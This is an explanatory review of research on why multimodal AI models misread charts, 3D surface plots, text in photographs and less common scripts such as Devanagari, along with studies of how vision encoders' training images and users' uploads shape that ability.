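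In some larger errors of this type, models read a peak two gridlines too low or placed a location in the neighbouring band of a contour map. Garre and colleagues suggest that, besides misjudging scales, models may make errors by reporting the value of a nearby printed label instead of estimating the position between labels, or by giving more decimal places than the chart supports.

### Surfaces drawn in three dimensions

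Three-dimensional surface plots produced some of the lowest scores on Chartography. The difficulty is partly geometric. A flat picture of a point with coordinates x, y and z has only two measurements, its horizontal position p and its vertical position q. For a plot with an upright z axis and no perspective,

p = a·x + b·y

q = c·x + d·y + e·z

where a to e depend on the viewing angle. Two equations can't determine three unknowns. A point near the top of the picture may be high on the surface, or it may be lower down and further back. A trained reader solves this by following the grid lines on the surface back to the x and y axes, which fixes two coordinates and leaves only the height to work out.

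No model used the grid. Models tended to treat distance on the page as distance in the data, and their answers scattered around the correct value. If they had used the grid but misjudged it slightly, their answers would probably have been closer to the correct value.

### Rules that the chart doesn't print

Some questions require knowing how professionals use a chart. One uses a US Department of Agriculture design chart for riprap aprons, the beds of loose rock that engineers lay where a drainpipe empties, to stop the water from washing away the soil. Each curve on the chart represents a pipe diameter and gives the length of apron needed for each rate of flow. The task is to find the apron's minimum width at the downstream end for a 48-inch pipe carrying 73 cubic feet per second.

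That flow is too low to appear on the 48-inch curve. Standard practice in this case is to use the lowest value that the curve shows, which is 26 feet. The width is the pipe's diameter plus that length:

4 + 26 = 30 feet

The accepted range is 29 to 31 feet. Many models extended the curve beyond its end instead. One of them got a length of about 32 feet and then added three diameters, a formula that Garre and colleagues describe as invented, for a total of 12 + 32 = 44 feet. Either mistake alone would have put the answer out of range, since the correct formula with the wrong length gives 36 feet and the wrong formula with the correct length gives 38.

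Better vision would not have fixed this, because a model can detect that the curve stops short of 73 and still fail to produce the step an engineer would take next. It would have to learn that step from text or from worked examples of people using such charts.

### One wrong reading, correct arithmetic

In many failed answers, the model chose the correct curve, formula and procedure but misread a single value, so its result was wrong. In the apron question, for example, a model that used the right formula but took the length as 32 feet would have added 4 and 32 correctly and still been six feet off.

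Arithmetic can also enlarge a reading error, especially when a question asks for a difference. Suppose a chart shows a price rising from 40 to 44, and a model reads the second value as 45. The reading is off by about 2%, but the calculated rise is 5 instead of 4, or 25% too high. Rounding too early has a similar effect. Dividing 7.4 by 2.6 gives 2.85, but rounding both to whole numbers first gives 2.33. Several models rounded values partway through, even when the question asked for precision.

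These answers are hard to check because nearly all the reasoning is sound. A reviewer who follows the logic and redoes the sums will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer has to reread each value from the chart, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

### Does thinking longer help?

If models failed mainly at planning and arithmetic, more time to reason should help a lot. The Chartography results include twelve models at both their default reasoning setting and a higher one. Eleven did better at the higher setting, and the median gain across all twelve was 4.5 points. The table shows eight of the pairs.

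| Model | Default effort | Higher effort | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5% | 45.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.5% | 34.8% | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 31.0% | +2.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.6% | 24.4% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.4% | 31.4% | +10.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.3% | 16.7% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 29.6% | +15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 15.9% | +4.6 |

Garre and colleagues take the small, uneven gains as a sign that perception often limits models, since more reasoning about a wrong reading can't correct it. This fits the failed answers they read. In many of them, the model kept its original misreading and worked out the consequences again at greater length instead of returning to the chart. Extra reasoning is also expensive. Raising the score from about 40% to 45% multiplied the cost per answer several times, and some configurations wrote more than 20,000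 tokens per answer but still scored lower than cheaper ones.

GPT-5.4 is hard to fit into this account, because its score more than doubled. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to use the visual tokens and correct a reading. Alternatively, GPT-5.4 may do so little reasoning by default that it was losing points on multi-step questions even when it had read the chart correctly. Default settings vary between developers, so a gain of 15 points for one model and 1 for another may reflect those settings more than how well each model reads images.

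### How many errors come from the figure?

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives counts of errors by cause, which Chartography lacks, but covers only materials science. It contains 1,340 problems from ten university textbooks. Seven multimodal models attempted the 315 problems that come with images, and the researchers sorted 781 wrong answers by cause, leaving out ambiguous ones and formatting errors.

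Taking the wrong data from the figure caused 68.9% of the errors. It was the main cause for every model, with shares from 62.6% to 78.0%. Gaps in subject knowledge caused 16.9%, miscalculation 6.9%, mistakes about shapes and spatial relations 4.1%, and misunderstanding the question 3.2%. The scoring accepted answers within 5% of the correct value, so an error as small as the one on the growth chart would usually have been marked correct unless the calculation enlarged it.

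The 68.9% could still overstate the role of perception. The analysis assigns each wrong answer a single cause, and a model reads the figure before it calculates anything. If a model misreads a value and would also have chosen the wrong formula, only one of the two errors is counted.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably misread less. The best of them, GPT-5, scored 53% on the problems with images and 75% on those without. The two groups contain different problems, so the images may not cause the whole gap.

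Accuracy varied with the kind of image. The models were right on only 26.8% of questions about plots of mechanical behaviour, such as how far a metal stretches under load, and 31.1% of those about plots of other material properties. On phase diagrams, which show what form a material takes at each temperature and composition, they reached 46.4%. Even there, misread data caused 85% of the errors, mostly wrong temperatures, axis values or positions along a curved boundary. On images of data tables, which print their values, accuracy was 66.5%. The questions about tables may also have been easier, but the gap of nearly 40 points between tables and mechanical plots is in line with what Xu and colleagues saw when they removed the labels from their charts.

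## Where do models go wrong on text in photographs and in less common scripts?

Natural photographs rarely contain charts or formulas, but they often contain text, on street signs, number plates, shop fronts and food packaging. So if models misread documents and charts mainly because they learned from natural photographs, they should do better on text in photographs. The comparison is imperfect because a model can sometimes match a photograph to its caption without reading the text in it.

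### Small, curved and tilted text

The most basic difficulty is that text in photographs can be very small. If a shop's eight-letter name takes up a twentieth of the width of a street photograph that is 896 pixels wide, the name is about 45 pixels wide, with between five and six pixels for each letter. Each visual token in Qwen2.5-VL covers a width of 28 pixels, so the name spans only two or three tokens, which also cover part of the surrounding wall.

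Text in photographs is also less regular than text on a printed page. Letters on a sign seen from the side look narrower towards the far end, and each letter around the rim of a coin sits at a different angle. Blur merges neighbouring strokes, glare can hide a letter completely, and decorative lettering changes the letters' shapes.

The benchmark CC-OCR has 7,058 samples, including 1,850 natural scenes, many with curved, blurred, inverted or crowded text. Rotating an image can be enough to cause errors. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model from 2024, transcribed an upright restaurant receipt correctly, but when the receipt was rotated it left out a dish and gave the subtotal as 412.108 instead of 325,600.

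Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CC-OCR v2*, rebuilt the benchmark around documents and removed its traffic signs, video advertisements and memes, so the new scores don't measure scene text. But they labeled every sample by its visual conditions. Dense small print, rotation and perspective distortion remained difficult. Most models also did worse on blurred images, although the evidence on blur is thin because 91.5% of the samples are clear. Claude Opus 4.8 had more trouble with curved text than Qwen3.7-Plus or Seed 2.0 Pro. In one case, a model attended to the right part of the page, a seal, but misread its small curved lettering.

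### Damaged photographs and damaged charts

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether visual damage affects charts more than text. Its benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 812 questions about images. The text group has 482 questions, covering documents, receipts, handwriting, screenshots and 52 photographs containing scene text. The chart group has 330, covering charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

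A program damaged every image in five ways: a blur like textured glass, motion blur, a rubbery distortion, a shift between the red, green and blue layers, and falling snow. Each came in three strengths, which makes 15 conditions. For each of 18 models, the researchers computed

worst-case retention = lowest accuracy in any of the 15 conditions / accuracy on clean images

The average was 0.826 for the text group and 0.676 for the chart group. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking had the best clean score on the chart group, 78%, but fell to about 49% in its worst condition. Gemini 3 Flash fell only from 72% to about 62%. The colour shift caused much of the loss, and at full strength several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on the chart group.

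A likely reason is that context can restore a damaged word, whereas nothing around a blurred bar gives away its height.

The result is weaker evidence about photographs than about text in general, because scene text makes up only about a tenth of the text group and has no published score of its own. The program also measured most of the damage in pixels, regardless of image size. A five-pixel shift harms a small image more than a large one, so if the charts were smaller, part of the gap comes from their size. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions without any image, so damage can't have much effect on those.

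### Misspelt signs

The expectations that help a model read a smudged word can also make it misread a clear one. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025), models read a MOTEL sign edited to "MMOTEL" as "MOTEL", and "PULLa" as "PULL". Models also change words on document pages, but a photograph gives them more context to guess from, because it shows the building as well as the word.

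To measure the problem, the team assembled TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,730 samples from seven public collections that include street scenes, number plates and industrial labels. They looked for text that isn't an ordinary word, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. In one task, the model transcribes the text. In the other, it picks the right transcription from a short list whose wrong options include lookalikes and other words in the same picture. The score is the average of the two tasks.

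People scored 96.8, while GPT-4o scored 45.3 and the best model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 48.3. Rewriting text into familiar words can't account for all of that gap, because the team also favoured hidden, faint and oddly lettered text, and misreading a number plate doesn't involve restoring a word.

The researchers then looked inside the language model. At each layer, they compared the probability of the correct token with that of the wrong token the model eventually wrote:

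tendency to err = P(wrong) / (P(wrong) + P(correct))

This tendency was lower in layers that paid more attention to the part of the image containing the text, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80. The proposed correction uses that pattern:

1. It estimates where the text is from the model's own attention, without a separate text detector.
2. It finds the layer that attends most to that region.
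3. It mixes that layer's vectors into the final layer's, at a weight of 0.1, before the model chooses a token.

The correction needs no training. It raised the TextHalu-Bench score by 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 4.1 for a small model called Mini-Monkey, but by only 0.6 for LLaVA-NeXT, which reads scene text poorly. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gain closes about a ninth of the gap between the model and people, and answers take a third longer. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 photographs with edited text added only about one point.

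SceneFaith, a newer test from *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), separates rewriting from ordinary misreading. An image generator produced 781 scenes in which one sign or label is misspelt and everything around it suggests the usual spelling. For example, a sign beside a dolphin might say "dolphiin". The researchers kept an image only if the misspelling was legible in a crop without the scene. They asked 15 models to read the text inside a red outline. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

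| Model | Copied as printed | Usual spelling restored | Other error | Usual spelling restored, blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 90.1 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 12.2 | 2.8 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1 | 19.5 | 2.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 48.5 | 37.9 | 13.6 | 47.4 |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3 | 58.5 | 9.2 | 60.5 |

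The average rewriting rate on clear images was 26%, compared with the 5% or less that Lee and colleagues found for scrambled words on document pages. The researchers designed these scenes to provoke the error, so the rates don't show how often models misread real signs. The misspellings are also milder than scrambling and resemble the one-letter changes in CHAOS-Bench.

That difference may also explain why the two studies disagree about word length. Lee and colleagues found that models rewrote mostly short words. On SceneFaith, the rate rose from 14% for words of four or five letters to 45% for words of ten or more. One wrong letter leaves most of a long word intact, but scrambling the word can move nearly every letter.

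To test how much the scene contributes, Cheng and colleagues painted everything outside the red outline grey. GPT-5.2's rewriting rate fell from 29.6% to 11.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking's from 44.4% to 24.3%, although the letters hadn't changed. Cropping to the sign, and enlarging it where necessary, lowered the rates further, to 5.6% and 7.6%. So size probably matters as well as context, at least for these two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with the crop than with the grey background.

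The grey background removes the scene's clutter as well as its meaning, so the researchers also pasted identical patches of text into two kinds of scene. Across 11 models, the average rewriting rate was 11.2% when the scene suggested the usual word and 6.9% when it suggested copying a code or identifier exactly. This effect is smaller than the one in the grey-background test, but harder to attribute to clutter.

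Two of the three Qwen3-VL sizes did worse when they reasoned before answering. In one case, the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model copied the printed "uher" correctly in its reasoning, questioned it and then answered "usher". The version without reasoning answered "uher", which was correct.

Fine-tuning looks more promising here than on TextHalu-Bench. After training on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images, Qwen3-VL-4B copied 83% of the clear signs exactly, up from 66%. But Cheng and colleagues say the result still needs to be tested on independent data, and it is unclear whether it would carry over to real photographs.

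### Hindi and Sanskrit print

Most of the evidence so far comes from English and Chinese. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) tested ten systems on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, Sanskrit and several other languages. A line along the top joins the letters of a word, and consonants can fuse into a single stacked shape called a conjunct. Vowel signs attach above, below or beside a letter, and a dot called the nukta turns one consonant into another, so many distinctions depend on marks as small as a decimal point.

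Singh rendered 100 Hindi sentences in five fonts and used 300 scans of historical print. The chrF++ score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters and words the output shares with the reference text.

| System | Rendered sentences | Real scans | Median character error rate on scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5 | 86.3 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 0% |
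| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.9 | 75.2 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.5 | 58.5 | 12.5% |
| EasyOCR (traditional) | 93.6 | 58.3 | 16.7% |
| olmOCR-7B | 93.4 | 40.5 | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 93.8 | 10.4 | 100% |

All ten systems scored between 91 and 98 on the rendered sentences, but their scores on the scans spanned 76 points. Performance on English documents poorly predicted the ranking on the scans. GPT-5.5 and olmOCR-7B both do well on English documents, but Qwen3-VL-8B, which runs on a single graphics card, beat them both on the scans.

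Poor image quality is only one possible reason for the drop. The scans are in Sanskrit instead of Hindi, and each contains a word or short phrase, which puts models built for whole pages at a disadvantage. A single error also lowers the score more when the text is short. If a model gets the middle letter of a five-letter word wrong, the character error rate is 20%, but half the two-letter sequences and all the three-letter ones are wrong. These problems affect every system, though, so they don't easily explain why GPT-5.5 scored 28 points below Gemini.

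On clean sentences, EasyOCR mostly misread numerals and confused characters or punctuation marks that look alike, while multimodal models made more mistakes with conjuncts, vowel signs and the nukta. These three made up 160 of the 255 errors by Unlimited-OCR, a specialised model.

DeepSeek-OCR's results on blurred sentences show how a mean error rate can mislead. Its median character error rate was 1.5%, the lowest of the systems tested, but its mean was 74%. One output was 71.6 times the length of the correct text because the model got stuck repeating itself. That output alone has an error rate of about 7,000%, which adds about 70 percentage points to an average over 100 images.

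Singh also trained a small language model to correct EasyOCR's Hindi output. It raised EasyOCR's chrF++ score by about one point but worsened the output of three other systems, because their mistakes differ from EasyOCR's. Correction could matter more on harder material. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) reports word error rates before correction of 36% for Hindi and 35% for Marathi on 20,000 news sentences. It attributes errors to vowel strokes that are ambiguous at low resolution and conjuncts that the software splits.

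### Scripts with very little data

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on rendered text in 158 scripts. It sorted the scripts into three groups, from most to least common on the web: Latin; nine others, including Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari and Japanese; and the remaining 148. The table gives the percentage of texts that a model transcribed with a character error rate of 5% or less.

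| Model | Latin | Nine other common scripts | Remaining 148 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3 | 82.7 | 7.7 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8 | 78.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5 | 67.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| Average of all 14 models | 87.6 | 60.0 | 2.3 |

The last group includes ancient scripts such as Linear B, but also Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use. Kargaran and colleagues suggest a threshold, where a model has either seen enough of a script or hasn't. An average over 148 scripts this varied can't show that, because a gradual decline within the group could produce the same average.

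Models seldom left the answer blank. On average they wrote in the wrong script 68% of the time, usually a familiar one. They read Gujarati as Devanagari, Thaana (the script of the Maldives) as Arabic and the old Irish script Ogham as Latin. dots.ocr was an exception and returned nothing in 42% of cases. Peng and colleagues saw a similar problem in documents in less common languages, where some models wrote unrelated English. Users who can't read the original script can't easily spot these errors.

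### Does a shortage of data cause the errors?

Scores on GlotOCR Bench fall as scripts become rarer online, and wrong answers shift towards common scripts. A lack of training examples could explain both patterns. But Kargaran and colleagues ranked scripts by their presence on the web, not by how much of each script a model saw in training, and rare scripts also differ from common ones in other ways.

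Some scripts are harder to read than others. Models nearly always identified Arabic script but still transcribed it poorly, probably because many of its letters look alike and some marks are optional. Japanese scored higher than Latin, although it is less common online and mixes three writing systems. That result depends on the images, since *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that open models sometimes have extreme error rates on Japanese. Rendering can also make a script harder to read. GlotOCR Bench prints Mongolian horizontally, although people write it vertically, and models often mistook it for Arabic.

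Languages that share an alphabet can have very different scores too. *All-in-One Multilingual Scene Text Recognition with Script-aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists CC-OCR results in which InternVL3.5-8B scores 80 on Spanish but 42 on German, close to its 38 on Arabic. German is common online, and Qwen3.5-9B scores 77 on it. Each language in CC-OCR has its own images, so some of these gaps may come from harder images. The same caution applies to the second version of CC-OCR, which has only 640 multilingual samples across 32 languages. Arabic and Luxembourgish were among the hardest languages in that version, but English was too for some models.

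Even if a shortage of data is the cause, the scores don't show which kind of data is missing. A rare script has little text for the language model to learn from, few photographs or scans for the vision encoder, and few fonts for making synthetic images. Google's font library has 1,907 font families for Latin and typically one for each of the 148 rarest scripts.

Kargaran and colleagues partly separated these by telling GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image. Accuracy on Chinese characters rose by more than 20 points, which suggests that the model had been choosing common characters over rarer ones that look similar. The hint made no difference for 125 of the 149 scripts tested. Knowing which letters to expect doesn't help a model that can't match them to shapes, but the cause could be the encoder or a language model that has rarely written those letters.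 Training one copy of a model on extra text in a rare script, and another on extra images of it, would distinguish these two causes.

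## What images are multimodal models trained on?

A shortage of training examples could explain why models misread rare scripts, and researchers often give the same explanation for pages, charts and formulas. As an argument about vision encoders, it runs as follows:

1. An encoder learns to represent whatever is frequent in its training images and useful for its training task.
2. Those images are mostly photographs with short captions.
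3. Pages, charts and formulas depend on other features, such as the shapes of small letters and the exact positions of marks.
4. Later training can't restore details that the encoder has learned to discard.
5. Multimodal models therefore read text-rich images worse than they describe photographs.

Papers that attribute the failures to training identify different problems with it. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, comes closest to the argument above. It notes that pretraining relies heavily on captioned images, which suit object recognition but don't teach a model how a figure fits into the document around it. *ChartNet* (2026) argues more narrowly that good training examples of charts are scarce. ChartQA, a widely used set of chart questions, covers only bar, line and pie charts, and most of its questions ask for values that a reader can look up in the chart.

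*Youtu-VL* (2026) attributes the failures to the training objective rather than the training images. Developers usually score a model only on the text it writes, which encourages it to drop visual details that the text doesn't need. If this is right, adding document pages to the training data won't help much unless the answers depend on small details on them.

### Birds, cars and the mix of images

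When OpenAI built CLIP in 2021, it tested how much the mix of training images matters. It trained the same model on two sets of equal size, one from a public collection of Flickr photographs and the other from CLIP's own web images. It then trained simple classifiers on each encoder's output vectors.

The two encoders had nearly the same average score over all the tests, 65.5% for Flickr and 66.6% for the web images. But the Flickr encoder got 47% of bird photographs right, against 35% for the web-image encoder, and only 31% of car photographs, against 50%. OpenAI guessed that this was because photographers take many pictures of birds, while cars are common in the web images. An encoder can therefore do well on average and badly on a subject it rarely saw in training. Both training sets contained mostly ordinary web pictures, so the experiment only suggests that the same is true of pages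 and charts.

### How much text web images contain

Many web images contain text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-spotting program on the nearly 2 billion images of LAION-2B, the public dataset used to train OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP. They found text in 54.6% of the images, including posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, found text in about 40% of Apple's 1.1 billion training images. They removed those images to make training more efficient and to stop misleading words in a picture from causing errors.

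The two studies used different detection programs, but LAION-2B's filtering may also explain part of the difference. The dataset includes an image and its caption only if OpenAI's CLIP gave the pair a similarity of at least 0.28, and CLIP favours images whose text matches the caption. Lin and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.336 for images with text and 0.322 for images without. Painting over the text lowered the first average to 0.297, while painting over random areas lowered it only to 0.326. Posters and book covers therefore probably make up a larger share of LAION-2B than of images on the web.

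Captions often repeat the text in their images. In 61% of the LAION-2B images with text, the caption shares at least one word with the image. The paper's introduction puts this above 90%, but its own counts give 61%. Even a shared "of" would count, so the 61% overstates meaningful overlap. On average, 28% of the words in these captions also appear in the image.

Reading therefore helps an encoder match a book cover to a caption that gives the title. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by training CLIP models on parts of LAION-2B. The models that learned from captions that repeat the text in an image became good at spotting text, but lost most of their ability to match images to text on ordinary tests.

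An encoder that can read a title may still be unable to read a full page, because captions usually repeat only a few of the words in an image, and large words more often than small ones. A caption is unlikely to quote the footnote on a scanned contract, for example, so contrastive training does little to teach the encoder to read it.

Dense text is also uncommon. Only about 2% of LAION-2B's images contain more than 100 separate words, and charts and documents make up about 1.3% of the images behind MetaCLIP, a later model of the same type. Two per cent of LAION-2B is still about 40 million images, which might be plenty if the encoder could read the text. But encoders like CLIP often shrink each training image to 224 pixels a side. A page with 50 lines of print then has about 4.5 pixels of height for each line, including the space between lines, which is too few to tell most letters apart.

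The images used to train encoders contain a great deal of text, so it is too simple to say that encoders learn mostly from photographs. But little of that text is both small and legible, and captions seldom depend on the small text.

### What CLIP could read in 2021

CLIP's early results fit this account better than the simple one. OpenAI tested CLIP both by having it pick the best match for an image from a list of candidate texts and by training a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors.

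| Test | Task | Picking from candidate texts | Classifier on CLIP's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews, rendered as images | Positive or negative? | 67.9% | 80.5% |
| Words cropped from photographs | Which word? | 90.0% | not reported |
| Handwritten digits | Which digit? | 88.4% | 99.2% |
| House numbers in street photographs | What is the whole number? | 51.0% | not reported |

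CLIP got only half of house numbers right even though they come from photographs, so experience with photographs does not seem to be all that matters. OpenAI noticed that it struggled with blurred images and repeated digits. CLIP did better on digitally rendered words, which were common in its training images.

The scores in the table aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get about half of the film reviews right. CLIP also didn't need to read a review closely to judge whether it was positive. Its 80.5% is about what a basic language program reaches by averaging word meanings and ignoring word order, while the best text models of the time reached 97.5%. CLIP seems to have recognised enough words to get the gist, which is roughly what matching captions requires, whereas people rarely include a house's number when they caption a photograph of it.

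The handwritten digits also bear on the claim that later training can't restore what the encoder discards. CLIP was wrong 11.6% of the time when it had to match a digit to a text, but a simple classifier working from the same encoder's vectors was wrong only 0.8% of the time. The encoder had kept nearly all the information needed to tell the digits apart, and the weak point was the link between that information and language. A finished model's poor reading therefore doesn't prove that its encoder lost the detail.

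However, a single digit that fills the image is an easy case. Qwen3.8's encoder gave almost the same vector to tiles with opposite stripes, so finer detail can be lost in an encoder, and the language model can't recover it.

### Rare subjects in the training data

Even among photographs, training data is very uneven. In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) counted how many of LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning examples contain each noun, visible object, pair of objects and way of asking a question. On average across these four categories, 97% of the entries appeared in only 14% of the examples. For objects alone, 98% appeared in 10%.

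They then thinned out the common entries. An entry e that appears in Nₑ examples gets the sampling probability

Pₑ = τ / Nₑ

where τ is a fixed threshold. With the threshold of 120 that they used for nouns, a noun found in 12,000 examples has a 1% chance of selection, while one found in 120 or fewer always passes. An example stays in the training set if enough of its entries pass. To add rare material, an image generator restyled pictures of rare objects, and a language model rewrote conversations with less common synonyms.

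The new data raised LLaVA-1.5's average score on eleven benchmarks by 4.36% in relative terms, without increasing the number of examples. A score of 60% would rise to about 62.6%.

It is less certain that rare subjects caused most of the model's mistakes. Song and colleagues found that wrong answers on two benchmarks tended to involve subjects that were rarer in training than those of correct answers. The rarer half of these mistakes covered 99.7% of all entries, but those entries also appeared in 69% of the training examples, so this half includes many fairly common subjects.

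The study also doesn't count types of image. A noun such as "revenue" could come from a chart, a scanned report or a photograph of an office, so the result can't show whether pages and charts are among the rare cases.

Some developers now correct for rarity before instruction tuning. For its caption data, *Youtu-VL* starts from a list of Chinese and English encyclopedia entries and collects images for each general concept until it has enough. Since this still favours common subjects, a second program keeps some of the images that lie far from most others in an encoder's vector space. The method balances subjects but doesn't guarantee a balance of image types, so a thousand pictures of football might include only one league table.

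### Documents in the 2026 mixtures

Developers of general models now add text-rich images on purpose. The Qwen Team did so for Qwen3-VL, and other recent models have similar collections.

*LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a large text-recognition set that is 75% synthetic data and 25% real images, which the developers filtered from more than 90 public datasets. They wrote the answers for document pages in Markdown and for tables in HTML, so the model also learns layout. The *Youtu-VL* team started with public datasets that people had labelled, but found the answers too short and the questions too alike. The team then had a language model write questions about PDFs, academic charts and photographed documents, and a multimodal model write detailed answers. A separate program produced millions more examples by rendering ordinary text as images and adding paper grain, shadows, blur and rotation.

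*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) hides parts of the text in document images during training. The choice of text used to be random, but now favours text that relates to the page's figures and charts. This probably teaches a model to connect a chart with the paragraph that explains it. It may also have a drawback, because supplying hidden words from context is close to rewriting the text.

The *Intern-S2-Preview* team built its extra data from scientific PDFs, mostly in the life sciences, chemistry and materials science. A parser cuts out each figure, table and equation, and the team puts these back among the paragraphs in order. To check that the images matter, it measures how well a language model predicts the page's text with and without them:

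visual gain = perplexity without images − perplexity with images

Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better. If a page's perplexity falls from 12 to 9 once the model is given the figures, the visual gain is 3. A decorative photograph would produce almost no gain.

The *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of document and text-recognition images above its natural level in a pretraining mixture of about 30 billion tokens. The developers did this because, in small multimodal training runs, their Zamba2 language model matched a Llama 3 model of similar size on general images but did worse on documents and text recognition. If the runs differed only in the language model, the encoder's training images can't explain the gap, but training on more documents could still be a good remedy.

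These mixtures make the argument weaker for today's models. The encoder may first learn from web images and captions, but *Youtu-VL* then trains it together with the rest of the model on about 2.4 trillion tokens, some of them text. The text-recognition examples come in the last 0.6 trillion. So the encoder can learn what pages require, though only after it has learned from far more captioned images. *ChartNet* says that developers of even the best open models disclose too little about how they select data, which makes it hard to compare the proportions.

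### What users send

The right mixture of training images depends on what people use the models for. For *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) collected 200,000 conversations about images from a free website where people compare models. To their surprise, most questions required reading text in the image, and many concerned homework or diagrams. However, the site's users probably work mainly in technical fields. About 15% of the conversations also began with a picture supplied by the site, and some of those pictures came from existing datasets of charts, documents and scene text.

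Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, studied a broader group, a random sample of 42,617 conversations with uploaded images from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, in August and September 2024. To protect privacy, a language model summarised each conversation and then labelled the summary with one or two kinds of task, so the researchers never saw the images.

The most common label was recognising objects, scenes and their features. The paper's two counts differ on text extraction, with 7,136 conversations in one and 3,804 in the other. Adding data analysis and document processing to text extraction brings the totals closer, to 9,300 and 10,108. Because one conversation can have two of these labels, the three together cover at most 22% to 24% of conversations.

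The labels understate how often users send text-rich images. Under reasoning and recognition, for example, the paper lists unit-conversion problems from a worksheet and a request to turn a database diagram into tables. Other users asked for an explanation of classroom slides or help with code in a screenshot. Ye and colleagues suggest that people upload screenshots of code and spreadsheets to avoid retyping them.

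Two people also checked 200 of the conversations and judged that only 30% of the tasks needed an image, while text would have been enough for the rest. This suggests that many of the images mainly carried words or numbers.

Dense text is rarer in web images than in these uploads. A worksheet or a screenshot of code can easily contain more than 100 words, but only about 2% of LAION-2B's images do. None of these studies sorted training images and users' images into the same categories, so the size of the mismatch is unknown. The Copilot sample excludes business and school accounts, which probably send more documents than personal accounts do. It also dates from soon after Copilot began to accept images, and users' habits may have changed since.

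Training on what users send seems to help. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model twice, once on their user conversations and once on LLaVA-Instruct-158K, an older set of questions and answers about everyday photographs. The model trained on the conversations scored 17 points higher on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. The images can't explain the whole gain, because the replies in the new data came from 45 different models, including some of the strongest of 2024, and its homework questions are good practice for MMMU.

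## Does training the vision encoder on more pages and charts help?

Testing whether an encoder's training images cause the failures requires changing the images and keeping everything else the same. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, where they studied why self-supervised encoders, which learn from images alone, read text and charts worse than CLIP. CLIP's captions might give it an advantage, but the training images might also matter, because self-supervised encoders usually learn from different ones, many of them photographs of single objects.

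### Two billion images, filtered two ways

Fan and colleagues took 2 billion web images from the collection behind MetaCLIP. They used the training method of DINOv2, which teaches an encoder to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image, and trained the same 2-billion-parameter encoder on three selections:

1. all the images
2. the 50.3% that contain any readable text
3. the 1.3% that contain charts, tables or documents

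SmolVLM2, a small multimodal model, sorted the images by answering a yes-or-no question about each one. Every encoder trained on 2 billion examples at 224 by 224 pixels, so images in the smaller selections were repeated. The 1.3% selection has about 26 million images, each used about 77 times.

The researchers then froze each encoder, attached it to the language model Llama 3 8B and trained the connector and the language model on the same instruction data. For comparison, they did the same with a CLIP encoder of equal size, trained on all the images and their captions. The reading score is the average score on four tests: ChartQA, OCRBench (a mixture of text-reading tasks), TextVQA (text in photographs) and DocVQA (scanned documents).

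| Encoder and training images | Reading score | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | DocVQA | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 | 72.2 |
| Self-supervised, all images | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 72.8 |
| Self-supervised, images with text | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 73.0 |
| Self-supervised, charts, tables and documents | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 70.7 |

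Selecting the training images raised the reading score by 13.6 points, which put the encoder ahead of CLIP even though it trained without captions. The ChartQA score doubled and DocVQA rose by 13 points, while the score on general questions fell by 2.1 points. Selection helped about as much as a large increase in scale, since a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained on 8 billion unfiltered images averages 39.4 on the same four tests.

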